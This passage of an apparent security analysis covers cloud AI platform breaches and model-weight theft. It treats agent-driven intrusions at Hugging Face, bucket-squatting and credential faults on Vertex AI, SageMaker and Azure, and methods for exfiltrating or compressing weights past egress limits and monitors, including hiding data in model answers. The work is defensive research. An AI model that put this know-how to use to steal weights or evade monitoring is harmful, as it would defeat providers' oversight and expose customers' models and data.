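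Wiz had stopped soon after that step, judging that it could have gone further. The 2026 intruder did go further, on a different part of the platform. This supports Wiz's judgment about how much an attacker could do with a node's identity, although the clusters may have differed in unpublished ways.

A node's credential appears to have given less access than in 2024, when it was enough to list every pod. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, obtained a node's credential and could read the records for that node and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for broader lists and for stored secrets. Hugging Face may have tightened the permissions, or this cluster may always have been stricter. The restriction stopped one agent, but another got around it through the storage driver.

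Hugging Face also handled secrets unevenly. After the 2024 intrusion into Spaces, it began using a key management service for customers' Spaces secrets, according to vpnMentor's *Hugging Face Reports Unauthorized Access to AI Platform*. Two years later, its own dataset workers still had a fixed database password in their settings, and its signing key was stored where a cluster administrator could read it.

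### Detection at machine speed

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. The company uses language models to sort security signals, and that system linked the relevant ones. But it did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call staff, and the intrusion continued through a weekend.

That failure probably did more harm than the agents' speed. Nearly ten hours passed between the theft of the worker's token and root access on a node, so a person who received an early alert would have had time to shut down the dataset workers. After that, the time available to respond shrank quickly. The intruder set up self-restarting programs on eleven nodes, so deleting individual pods would not have been enough to remove it. It gained control of two clusters in one second, too fast for a human to step in, so only a narrower credential would have helped at that stage.

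The volume of activity also made the evidence harder to interpret. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. Most of the campaign's actions failed. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, puts the number that sent data out at 56, or about 0.3 per cent of the campaign's actions. The agents encoded much of their traffic, and a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Forged tokens add to the difficulty because the legitimate issuer has no record of creating them.

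Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The reconstruction came too late to limit what the intruder reached.

### What Hugging Face rebuilt

According to its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face fixed the faults in dataset processing, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It replaced the affected credentials, began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, and asked users to replace their access tokens. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that the attack forced the company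 to rebuild roughly a third of its systems, a proportion that does not appear in the disclosure.

Closing the dataset faults protects against a repeat of this entry, much as the 2024 repairs dealt with the one Wiz used. The block on the metadata address and the stricter rules about which pods a cluster will accept should help against the next attack, whichever upload carries it. Either change could have forced the 2026 intruder to find another route from its first worker to the rest of the platform.

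## What researchers reached on the AI services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Public findings show security failures in the AI services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft too, so the problem is not limited to young companies such as Hugging Face and Replicate or smaller cloud providers such as DigitalOcean. The breach at SAP, a large and established company, had already suggested this. On the three largest clouds, however, researchers usually gained narrower access, and much of it stayed within a single customer's account.

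The researchers found three kinds of fault. The first occurs within a single customer's account, where large customers keep many employees, programs and models, and lets one of these reach another's files. It isn't a tenant escape because it affects nobody outside the company, but the company can still lose a model. The second lets one customer reach another, which is the chief worry about shared hosting. The third lets a customer reach the provider's own software and systems, and the danger to other customers depends on what those systems hold and control.

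### A malicious model on Vertex AI

Vertex AI, which Google now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is Google's service for training and running models. Customers keep their files and models in projects, which Google Cloud uses to group resources and permissions. A deployed model runs in a separate project that Google owns and manages, which Google calls a tenant project.

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported two faults in Google's Vertex AI. The first concerned custom jobs, which run a customer's code to train or tune a model. Anyone with permission to create such a job could run code under a Google-supplied identity that could read, write and delete every storage bucket (a named store for files) in the customer's project.

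For the second, the team altered a model so that deploying it opened a command line, then deployed it in a test project. The model's container ran under a service account, an identity for programs, called custom-online-prediction. The account could not create or change anything, but it had broad read access. The team found three Kubernetes clusters in the tenant project, downloaded the container images of all the deployed models, and copied the buckets that held the models. The buckets also contained adapters for tuned language models, which customers could not export through Google's console. An attacker could therefore have obtained weights that their owner had no ordinary way to download.

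The team matched identifiers in the copied buckets to the list of models in its own project and found that some of the deployments belonged to colleagues on other teams. The attack had therefore reached other users within the same customer's organization. In a realistic case described by Unit 42, a company's engineer downloads a poisoned model from a public hub and deploys it in the same project as the company's valuable models.

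Both faults also gave the team access to Google's restricted container images, which crossed the boundary between customer and provider. The team could not establish how far that access extended. Google fixed both faults before publication.

### Google's own account of model theft

The next vulnerability, CVE-2026-2473, crossed the boundary between customers, according to Google. The 20 February 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists "cross-tenant remote code execution, model theft, and poisoning" as possible results. The attacker did not need an account with the victim's organisation or any credential.

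The fault was in Vertex AI Experiments and depended on how Google names buckets. Each bucket name in Google Cloud must be unique across all customers. If software derives a bucket's name from information an outsider can find, the outsider can create that bucket first, which security researchers call bucket squatting. The victim's software may then use the bucket as if the victim owned it.

Outside researchers often have to infer what an attacker could have reached. Google could examine its own code and had little reason to exaggerate, so its admission that models could have been stolen carries more weight than an outsider's estimate. But the entry is only a few sentences long, describes no test, and gives no sign that anyone exploited the flaw.

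### An agent with Google's credentials

In March 2026 the Palo Alto Networks team examined a part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that the team deployed an agent with a tool that requested the agent's credentials from the metadata service, much as Wiz had done at Hugging Face. The credentials belonged to an identity that Google attached by default, and they gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project. A company that kept its weights in that project would have exposed them to any agent it deployed there.

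The team used the same credentials to open Google's private registries. It downloaded images containing the core software of Google's agent service, which ordinary customer accounts could not fetch. It also read deployment files in the tenant project and found the name of another restricted bucket, but could not open the bucket.

The team had crossed from one program to the rest of a customer's project, and from customer to provider, but it had not reached another customer. It might have done so if the credentials had let it replace Google's images, since other customers' agents presumably start from them, but Google confirmed that separate controls prevented any replacement. At Hugging Face in 2024, by contrast, access to the shared registry included permission to overwrite images.

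Google responded mainly by documenting how the identities work and advising customers to supply their own service account with fewer permissions. This is weaker than a safer default because it protects only customers who follow the advice.

### Diverted uploads and whose models they exposed

Hadad (2026), from the same Palo Alto Networks team, reported in June in *Pickle in the Middle* that the upload function in Google's Python library for Vertex AI also had a naming fault. If a customer did not specify a bucket for an upload, the library built a name from the project's identifier and the region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

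An attacker who knew the project identifier, which is often public, could create the bucket first and open it to any logged-in Google Cloud user. The victim's library would then upload the model to it. In Hadad's test, an automatic function detected the new file after 0.8 seconds and replaced it with a malicious one after 1.4 seconds. Google's software retrieved the file about a second later. When the victim deployed the model, the pickle file inside ran the attacker's code and sent out the service account's credentials.

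That account was custom-online-prediction, which the team had also used to copy neighbouring models in 2024. It could read models from other deployments "within the same tenant project", including a complete model with its trained weights. Google had fixed the specific faults in the 2024 report, but the account either still had access to other deployments or had regained it.

The evidence suggests that the "other deployments" belonged to the same victim, not to unrelated customers. Unit 42 had described the tenant project used for tuning as dedicated to the customer's own project, and the deployed models whose origins it traced in 2024 came from that project. It also describes the tenant project for an agent as dedicated to that one deployment. Hadad worked in a test environment and does not report opening an unrelated customer's model. The attacker would have crossed from one customer to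 another by diverting the upload, then moved among the victim's models. To reach a third customer, the attacker would have had to divert one of that customer's uploads too.

An attacker could also steal the model more simply, without stolen credentials. The victim's library had already uploaded the model to a bucket that the attacker owned, and the attacker's function downloaded the original before replacing it. An attacker who only wanted a copy did not have to win the race or run any code on Google's machines. A large model would have been no harder to take this way, because the victim's own software performed the transfer.

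The attack worked only if the customer left the bucket's name blank and the default bucket for that region did not yet exist. The risk was therefore in a company's first upload in a region.

Google gave the report its top severity rating, added a random value to the bucket's name, and later added an ownership check. Google's February bulletin lists the mitigation for Experiments under version 1.133.0, but Hadad found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. If these are versions of the same library, as they appear to be, then Google, like Hugging Face after 2024, had repaired one part of its system while another part still had much the same flaw.

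None of these findings on Vertex AI shows access to the weights of Gemini, Google's frontier model, or of another developer's closed model served there. Unit 42 refers to exporting language models, but the files it shows are adapters. A stolen adapter cannot run without the larger model it adjusts, although it may reveal something about the data its owner used. The researchers were exploring what a customer's deployment could reach, so the lack of reported access to closed models is only weak evidence of how well Google protects them.

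### Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock

Two years earlier, in February 2024, researchers found the naming problem in Amazon's SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without writing code, according to Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly*. Canvas stored its files in a bucket named after the region and the customer's account number. An attacker who claimed the name first would have received the datasets the victim imported, and could have altered them before training. This is the strongest public finding on access between customers in SageMaker, and it concerns training data, not weights.

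The researchers found related faults in five other AWS services. One was CloudFormation, which sets up cloud resources from templates. In some circumstances, an attacker could have altered a victim's template so that it created an administrator role in the victim's account. The attacker needed a 12-character code that was impractical to guess, but Aqua Security found many such codes in public software repositories. An administrator could ordinarily read any weights stored in the account, so a company that uses SageMaker carefully may still have a model stolen through a service unrelated to AI.

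AWS fixed the SageMaker fault 38 days after the report. The researchers presented their work at two large security conferences in August 2024, so Google had a public warning about this type of mistake 18 months before its own bulletin. Amazon did not eliminate this type of mistake either, and in September 2026 AWS (2026) warned customers about a predictable bucket name in a security-scanning product and advised them to check that they owned the bucket.

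Other SageMaker findings involve attacks within one customer's account. SageMaker's Python library signs certain files so that it can detect tampering before it runs them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how the library revealed the signing key to anyone allowed to look up a training job. A colleague who could also write to the job's storage could have planted files that the library would later run. In May, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) described a similar exposure for deployed models and a second component that did not check signatures at all. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) described another exposed key, in pipelines, and stated that the attack was limited to users "within the same AWS account".

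An attacker who exploited the May faults could have replaced a model file and run code in the container that served it. This could have allowed tampering and perhaps theft, but only by someone who already had considerable access to the customer's files. Default permissions make such access more common than it should be. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* criticises several AWS services, including SageMaker, for default roles that grant permissions as broad as full S3 access.

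Fewer findings have been published about Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on AI models, and they concern its tools for agents. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* warns that the default permissions are too broad. According to a summary by zabuqasem, these permissions let any agent read and change the stored memory of every other agent in the same account.

BeyondTrust, an identity security company, found a different problem in the tool that runs code for Bedrock agents. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* explains that the tool's sandbox blocked most network traffic but allowed domain name lookups, which code inside could use to send out hidden data. AWS released a fix in November 2025, withdrew it two weeks later because of technical problems, and changed the documentation instead. Customers who relied on the sandbox to keep their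 data in had less protection than its name suggested, though the flaw gave nobody access to another customer.

There appears to be no public report of one customer copying another's model from SageMaker, or of anyone reaching the weights of a model served through Bedrock.

### Microsoft's AI services

The clearest case of researchers crossing between customers at Microsoft was on Azure Health Bot, a service for building medical chatbots. The service could fetch data from web addresses that customers supplied. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (Data Connection Endpoints)* (2024), researchers redirected such a request to Azure's metadata service and obtained a token that gave them management access to an internal Microsoft subscription governing customers' resources. Tenable's *Compromising Microsoft's AI Healthcare Chatbot Service* recounts that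 they listed hundreds of resources belonging to other customers and then stopped. They did not report finding weights.

A token from the metadata service does not always give access to other customers' resources. In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024), the researchers reached an internal database in an environment shared by customers, but said only that this could affect other tenants. They also obtained tokens from Azure's machine learning studio for an internal Microsoft subscription. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure AI/ML Studio Information Disclosure* rates that fault Low because the researchers had no reason to believe the tokens gave access to other customers' resources.

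Azure Machine Learning is Microsoft's closest counterpart to Vertex AI and SageMaker. Orca Security found that someone who could edit certain scripts in a customer's storage could make the service run them under a more powerful identity. This again concerned users within a single customer's organisation, and Microsoft replied that the behaviour was intended.

Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, matters more to developers of frontier models. Unit 42's *Lost in Resolution* describes a flaw in late 2024 that let several customers choose the same web address for their service. That address led to a machine outside Microsoft's network, and whoever controlled the machine could have intercepted requests, uploaded files and access keys. Within two days of reporting the flaw, the researchers saw that Microsoft had corrected it. The flaw gave no way to reach the models'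 weights.

Microsoft published a more serious but less informative notice in July 2026. *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) rates a fault in Azure OpenAI 9.9 out of 10 for severity. As in the Health Bot case, an attacker could make the provider's server send a request on the attacker's behalf. The attacker needed only low privileges, and the effects could extend beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft had already fixed the fault and recorded no exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53767* records an earlier fault of the same type in Azure OpenAI.

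The score indicates that an attacker could have read confidential information, but Microsoft does not state what kind. It could have been customers' prompts, their tuned models or something else. The notice therefore does not show whether OpenAI's weights were within reach. The notices on Azure Machine Learning and on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, are similarly brief. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49746* (2025), stack.watch's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) and Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) all describe faulty permission checks but not what those checks protected.

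Microsoft argues that models are ordinary software running inside virtual machines, with no special ability to break out, and that a customer's tuned models stay in the customer's tenant. Wiz's escape through NVIDIA's toolkit had only a minor effect on one target, which seems to have been Azure, but virtual machines do not protect against misused credentials.

SiliconANGLE reports that researchers at the security company Rubrik also escaped the sandbox that isolates running code in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and reached supporting systems in Azure. Microsoft patched the flaw, which could have exposed a customer's documents. Public findings on Microsoft's services do not describe anyone copying a customer's tuned model or a closed model's weights.

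### Names and identities

The table sets out the main findings by the line they crossed.

| Finding | Line crossed | Model weights | Provider's rating and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, malicious model, 2024 | Between users of one customer; customer to provider | Models and adapters in the same project copied | No rating reported; fixed |
| Vertex AI Experiments, February 2026 | Between customers | Theft and tampering possible, according to Google | High; fixed in a new version |
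| Vertex AI agents, March 2026 | Between programs of one customer; customer to provider | None reported; any in the project's storage were readable | No rating reported; new documentation and advice |
| Vertex AI uploads, June 2026 | Between customers | The uploaded model and the victim's other deployed models | Top severity; fixed in 41 days |
| SageMaker Canvas, 2024 | Between customers | None; training data exposed | No rating reported; fixed in 38 days |
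| SageMaker model-signing key, May 2026 | Between users of one customer | Model files replaceable | "Important"; new version, with existing models to be rebuilt |
| Bedrock code tool, 2025 | None of the three; data could leave the sandbox | None | Fix withdrawn; new documentation |
| Azure Health Bot, 2024 | Customer to provider; between customers | None reported | Critical; fixed |
| Azure OpenAI web address, 2024 | Customers' traffic sent outside Azure | None | No rating reported; corrected within two days |
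| Azure OpenAI, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Critical; fixed |

The large clouds have had boundary failures too, but only on Vertex AI is there evidence that one customer could take another's weights. Most of the failures in the table were errors of identity or naming, in which a program received a credential with too many permissions or software trusted a name without checking who owned it.

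Only two of Wiz's six routes broke a container, so the specialist platforms differ less from the large providers in this respect than the talk of container escapes suggests. They differ more in how many customers a stolen credential affected. At SAP and DigitalOcean, it gave access to a cluster that many customers shared. On Vertex AI, the prediction account also had more access than it needed, but the tenant project apparently limited the damage to one customer. Large providers do not always impose that limit, as Azure Health Bot shows.

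Separate projects did not protect against the naming faults, because all customers of a cloud choose bucket names from the same namespace. A virtual machine or a dedicated server would not have protected a diverted model either, because the model went to the attacker's bucket before it reached any machine that would run it.

In the public findings, the most common danger to a company with its own tuned model on one of these clouds comes from within the same project, through a downloaded model, an agent, or a colleague's account that has permission to deploy. The company can reduce this danger without changing provider by keeping its valuable models in a project where very few people can deploy anything, as Unit 42 recommends, and by giving each program an identity that can read only what it needs. Specifying a bucket that the company already owned would have prevented the diverted uploads.

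Some of the remaining work belongs to the provider. For example, a customer cannot narrow the permissions of an account inside Google's tenant project. Other repairs require both parties. Google and Amazon fixed their Python libraries, but customers who have not installed the new versions may still be running the faulty code. For the SageMaker faults of May 2026, AWS also tells customers to rebuild models made with the affected versions, because the exposed key may still be stored in the models' container settings.

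## When access to a machine becomes loss of the weights

Most of the researchers in the preceding cases stopped once they had a credential or permission that would have given them access to other customers' models. A thief would also have to find the weights, read them in usable form and get them out of the provider's network before someone intervened.

Public reports already document these steps for small models. Unit 42's researchers copied deployed models and adapters out of Google's tenant project, and the intruder at Hugging Face downloaded a 731 MB private file. Nobody has published a similar demonstration on a frontier model, so the evidence there is limited to arithmetic and experiments on smaller models.

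### A copied model cannot be recalled

After a breach, a provider can replace stolen passwords and keys, as SAP and Hugging Face did, but a model's owner can't disable a stolen copy, because it runs on the thief's machines without contacting the owner. The thief can also duplicate or publish it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak was a tenant escape, but the owner is in the same position however the weights got out.

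A thief also avoids most of the cost of making the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival reproducing either model would also need the data and methods. According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and hardware to run them. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or enforce usage rules on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

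For a company that fine-tunes a model on contracts or medical notes, the training data may be worth more than the model. Fine-tuning can leave traces of that data in the weights, and Unit 42 warns that stolen adapters can expose sensitive information. A thief with a copy can probe it for as long as they like without the owner having any log of the queries.

A frontier model's weights lose commercial value as better models appear, so a slow enough theft may yield a model nobody wants. For this reason, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, treat delay as a form of protection. They distinguish between thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, which a response team has a chance to stop, and leaks that last months or years. Delay protects private training data much less, because that data can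 stay sensitive for decades.

### How long copying takes

Two formulas give a first estimate:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

time to copy = size ÷ (compression factor × rate out)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file, and the rate out is how fast data can leave the network. Network speeds are given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits.

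A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, a thief could copy it out in about 13 minutes. At 1 Mbit/s, that would take about 93 days, or about 9 days if the thief could compress the file tenfold. A 100 MB adapter would take only about 13 minutes even at 1 Mbit/s.

| File | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
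| Model with one trillion parameters | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 52 seconds | 87 minutes | 6 days |
| Private file taken from Hugging Face | 731 MB | Under a second | 58 seconds | 97 minutes |
| Adapter | 100 MB | Under a second | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |

Large size alone doesn't prevent the theft of frontier weights, though people sometimes argue that it does. The intruder at Hugging Face was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, which would have been enough time to copy out a terabyte of weights at a steady 37 Mbit/s, a modest rate for a data centre. RAND argues that large size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, but this helps only if someone monitors transfers or limits their rate.

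Some thefts also bypass the connection that a provider would think to restrict, as the diverted uploads on Vertex AI did. A thief with a storage credential and an account on the same cloud might copy files from one bucket to another, which a limit on the machines that serve the model would not affect.

### How far a thief could compress a model

The compression factor was largely guesswork until Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models have to stay fast. A thief can accept a slow recovery that includes some retraining, provided it costs far less than training a model from scratch. The team asked how much smaller a model could get under those looser conditions.

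It tested two open models from the Qwen2 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. The models' parameters normally take 16 bits each. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, originally scored 56.5. At 1.15 bits per parameter, roughly a fourteenth of its original size, it scored 54.9 after retraining. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4.

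The 7-billion-parameter model lost much more. It fell from 70.5 to 65.5 at about 3 bits per parameter, 61.2 at 2.26 bits and 48.5 at 1.5 bits. The team retrained it on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so more retraining might have recovered some of the difference.

Brown and colleagues are generous in summarising their results as 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. Even the small model's good result looks weaker on their other measure, how well a model predicts ordinary web text. The 1.15-bit version was about one and a half times as uncertain about each next token as the original. Their most dramatic figure, a 160-fold compression of Meta's Llama-3-70B, means only that the compressed weights stayed close to the original ones. The team did not run full evaluations on that model, so the figure doesn't establish that it would still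 work.

These results also qualify the worked example, in which tenfold compression of a model that starts at one byte per parameter leaves 0.8 bits for each. The small model could not be compressed that far without a noticeable loss. Stopping at 1.15 bits would shrink the file by a factor of seven, and copying it would take 13 days. For gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already compressed, the factor would be less than four. A thief who targets an efficiently served model starts with a smaller file but can compress it less.

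### Hiding a theft in ordinary answers

The paper's theft scenario is harder for the attacker than most of the platform breaches would have been. The attackers already control a server that runs the model and can read the decrypted weights, but they cannot carry out a disk. The provider inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like normal answers, so the attackers must hide pieces of the model in answers to accounts they control. (Imitating a model by training another one on its answers is a separate matter, which requires no break-in and usually produces a weaker model.)

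The team based its estimates on a model roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB. It assumed that attackers control at most 200,000 of 100 million daily accounts and can use at most a tenth of each answer for hidden data. The table gives the results of the team's formula at those upper limits.

| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed model | Model compressed 32-fold |
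|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, a larger speedup than the compression gives. Serving only text from the machines that hold the weights, and producing images and speech elsewhere, would therefore remove much of the danger. The right-hand column is pessimistic, since 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per parameter, and the team did not test the quality of any large model at that level.

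The chance of detection is even less certain. Brown and colleagues assume it is fixed at 0.1 per cent a day, which gives the 188-day theft an 83 per cent chance of success. At 1 per cent a day, that would fall to 15 per cent. They offer no measurement to support either rate. They acknowledge that more activity by the attacker might increase the risk of detection, but their formula ignores this effect.

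A tenant who escapes on an ordinary hosting platform may not need to hide stolen data in the model's answers. If the compromised node can open its own connections to the internet, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, the earlier table of connection speeds is the better guide.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works regardless of the method of attack, because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB over the network. The provider doesn't have to recognise the theft. But the cap has to be enforced outside the machines an attacker might control, because someone with root on a node could switch off a limit that runs there. RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware to protect against leading state-sponsored groups.

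The cap also has to be high enough to let customers' answers through. In the scenario above, 100 million users receiving ten pages a day would receive about 3 TB a day, nearly the size of the model. With a cap at that level, a thief who could use all the traffic would get the entire model out in little more than a day. The text-only theft takes 16 years because the attackers can use only one part in 5,000 of the traffic.

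An egress limit therefore protects best when a model is very large and produces relatively little output. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers' best models may often fit that description. Providers don't have to send users' prompts back out, and they can compress each answer by encoding only how it differs from what a weaker model would have written. The essay acknowledges that egress limits suit weaker, heavily used models less well.

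*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a hypothetical future 100 TB model that writes a short book for every person on Earth. If each token took a tenth of a bit to send, the books would total 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. But in the small experiment published with the essay, compression got below one bit per token and seemed unlikely to reach a tenth of a bit without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would total 100 TB, the same size as the model, leaving no margin. The essay gives about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence.

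Later work has compressed answers further. Rinberg and colleagues reduced chat text to about 9 per cent of its encoded size, without losing any text, by adapting the compressing model to the topic. They also tried an extreme version in which a weaker model asks ten yes-or-no questions, the strong model sends only the answers, and the weaker model writes the response. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. But it did nearly as well on most of these tests when it answered its own questions, so a cap that tight would deprive customers of much of what they pay for.

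Operators can also reduce the share of traffic a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) had a separate, trusted server rerun the model on the same requests and check whether each token was one the model would plausibly have produced. Hidden data shows up as deviations. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable to a thief. For a 1 TB model that sends out about 1 TB of data each day, the minimum theft time would rise from one day to more than 200. That example assumes the weights are uncompressed, and shrinking them sevenfold would cut the time to about a month. The check also covers only the model's answers, so it would not stop weights from leaving through a node with another route to the internet.

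Changing the weights themselves seems to offer less protection. Brown and colleagues retrained a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent more costly. They also considered a server that regularly rearranges the weights so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together, but found that an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement. Their third defence was a hidden mark recording when and where a copy was in use. It cannot stop a theft, but it could help an owner trace one. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary retraining, though the team did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

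Some experts RAND interviewed thought egress limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Both could be right about different models. For a very large model that answers in text, a cap can extend the time needed to copy the weights from minutes to months. An adapter is small enough to be stolen under almost any cap that leaves a service usable. A platform such as Hugging Face must also let customers download entire models, so a thief with a valid credential may look much like an ordinary customer. For most tenants' models, protection depends on credentials, isolation and a quick response.

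### What one compromised machine holds

For an attacker, controlling a machine is nearly equivalent to having the model's weights if the whole model fits on that machine, as gpt-oss-120b does, and the hardware does not encrypt memory in use. A platform may also load many customers' adapters alongside one shared model, so a single compromised machine could expose all those customers at once.

Larger models are often split, or sharded, across several accelerators. The 1 TB model would need at least thirteen accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, before counting the memory that requests use. At eight accelerators per machine, it would occupy at least two machines, so an attacker on one of them would find only part of the model in memory. That part may be a run of consecutive layers or a slice of every layer, depending on the system, but neither will run as a complete model.

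Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than the whole, which seems reasonable, but they do not measure it, and its value remains an open question. A thief would have to train replacements for the missing parts, and the cost presumably depends on how much is missing. Sharding may also become a weaker obstacle as hardware improves, because one machine with eight newer accelerators can hold a terabyte.

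Sharding does not protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Each machine loads its shard from storage, and its credential may open the complete set of files. An attacker who reaches the control plane can also reach the remaining machines, and the Hugging Face intruder's move between clusters suggests that this can happen quickly.

Splitting a model across machines can help a thief if the provider limits each machine's outbound traffic separately. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. A hundred servers limited to 1 Mbit/s each could together send out the 1 TB model in 22 hours, while a single server would take 93 days. The cap needs to apply to the data centre's total outbound traffic.

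An attacker can also compromise a host without coming close to obtaining the weights, as Wiz did in its second breach of Replicate. To judge whether an escape endangered a model, its owner needs to know whether the node held the whole weights file or a credential for it, and how fast an attacker could copy data out before someone cut the connection.

### Altered weights

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage among the threats to AI systems. Neither an egress limit nor the model's size protects against tampering, for instance through a shared image registry like Hugging Face's, because the attacker sends data in rather than out.

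Theft mainly harms the owner and anyone the thief later uses the model against, whereas tampering can affect every later user of the original. An altered coding model might insert a weakness into software, and customers would have little reason to suspect the model if its other answers seemed normal. An owner who discovers the change and has a clean copy can restore it, but cannot undo what customers have already done with the altered model's answers.

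Regenerating answers on a trusted server could reveal some of this tampering, because an altered model will sometimes choose different tokens from the original. The comparison fails if the trusted server loads its weights from the same altered file. An owner can guard against that by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the original weights, storing it where the platform's credentials can't access it, and checking the file against it before each load.

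## How frontier models are served and what their customers can run

Most of the attacks described so far began with code that the attacker supplied, usually inside an uploaded model or container. People who pay to use Claude, GPT or Gemini usually send only text, images or documents, which the provider's software passes to a model that the provider chose and loaded. They can't load their own model, so they can't use the most common way into the platforms that were breached.

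This counts against the fifth premise, that the systems serving frontier models are similar enough to the compromised platforms to fail in the same way. But it concerns only how an attacker gets in. A frontier service also depends on accelerators, open-source software, internal networks and staff accounts, and some of its customers can run code.

### Who holds the weights

OpenAI and Anthropic run their own services, largely on clusters they rent from cloud companies. Each developer decides which people and programs may open its weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists encryption of the weights in storage and in transit. It doesn't list encryption in use, so the cloud company's staff might be able to read the weights if they took full control of a machine.

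A developer can also hand its model to a cloud company to sell. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the developer delivers the model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team controls, with a separate account for each developer in each region. Developers have no access to these accounts, which Amazon presents as a protection for customers because developers can't see their prompts. Developers also can't inspect the logs of the machines that hold their weights, so they presumably depend on Amazon to notice a theft.

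Cloud providers don't always host the weights of the models they sell. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, separately from OpenAI's own service. But when Claude became available through Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation. On Vertex AI, Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so no second company needs a copy of the weights.

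The third arrangement puts a closed model in the customer's data centre. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on its Distributed Cloud hardware at a customer's site, including sites with no internet connection. The customer's administrators have physical control of the machines, and Google relies partly on confidential computing to keep those administrators from reading the model. An egress limit does little here, because a thief on the premises doesn't need the network to copy the weights.

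| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can run code near them | What separates that code from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, often on rented machines | The developer's staff and its models under test; customers only through special features | Access rules for staff, sandboxes, network rules |
| Closed model sold by a cloud | Usually the cloud company | The cloud's staff; customers of neighbouring services on the same cloud | Separate accounts, virtual machines, identity rules |
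| Closed model at the customer's site | The customer, in a form it should not be able to read | The customer's administrators | Hardware encryption and checks on the software |

The last column is partly inference, because the providers describe these kinds of barriers but don't say where each one sits relative to a particular model's weights.

### What a text-only service leaked

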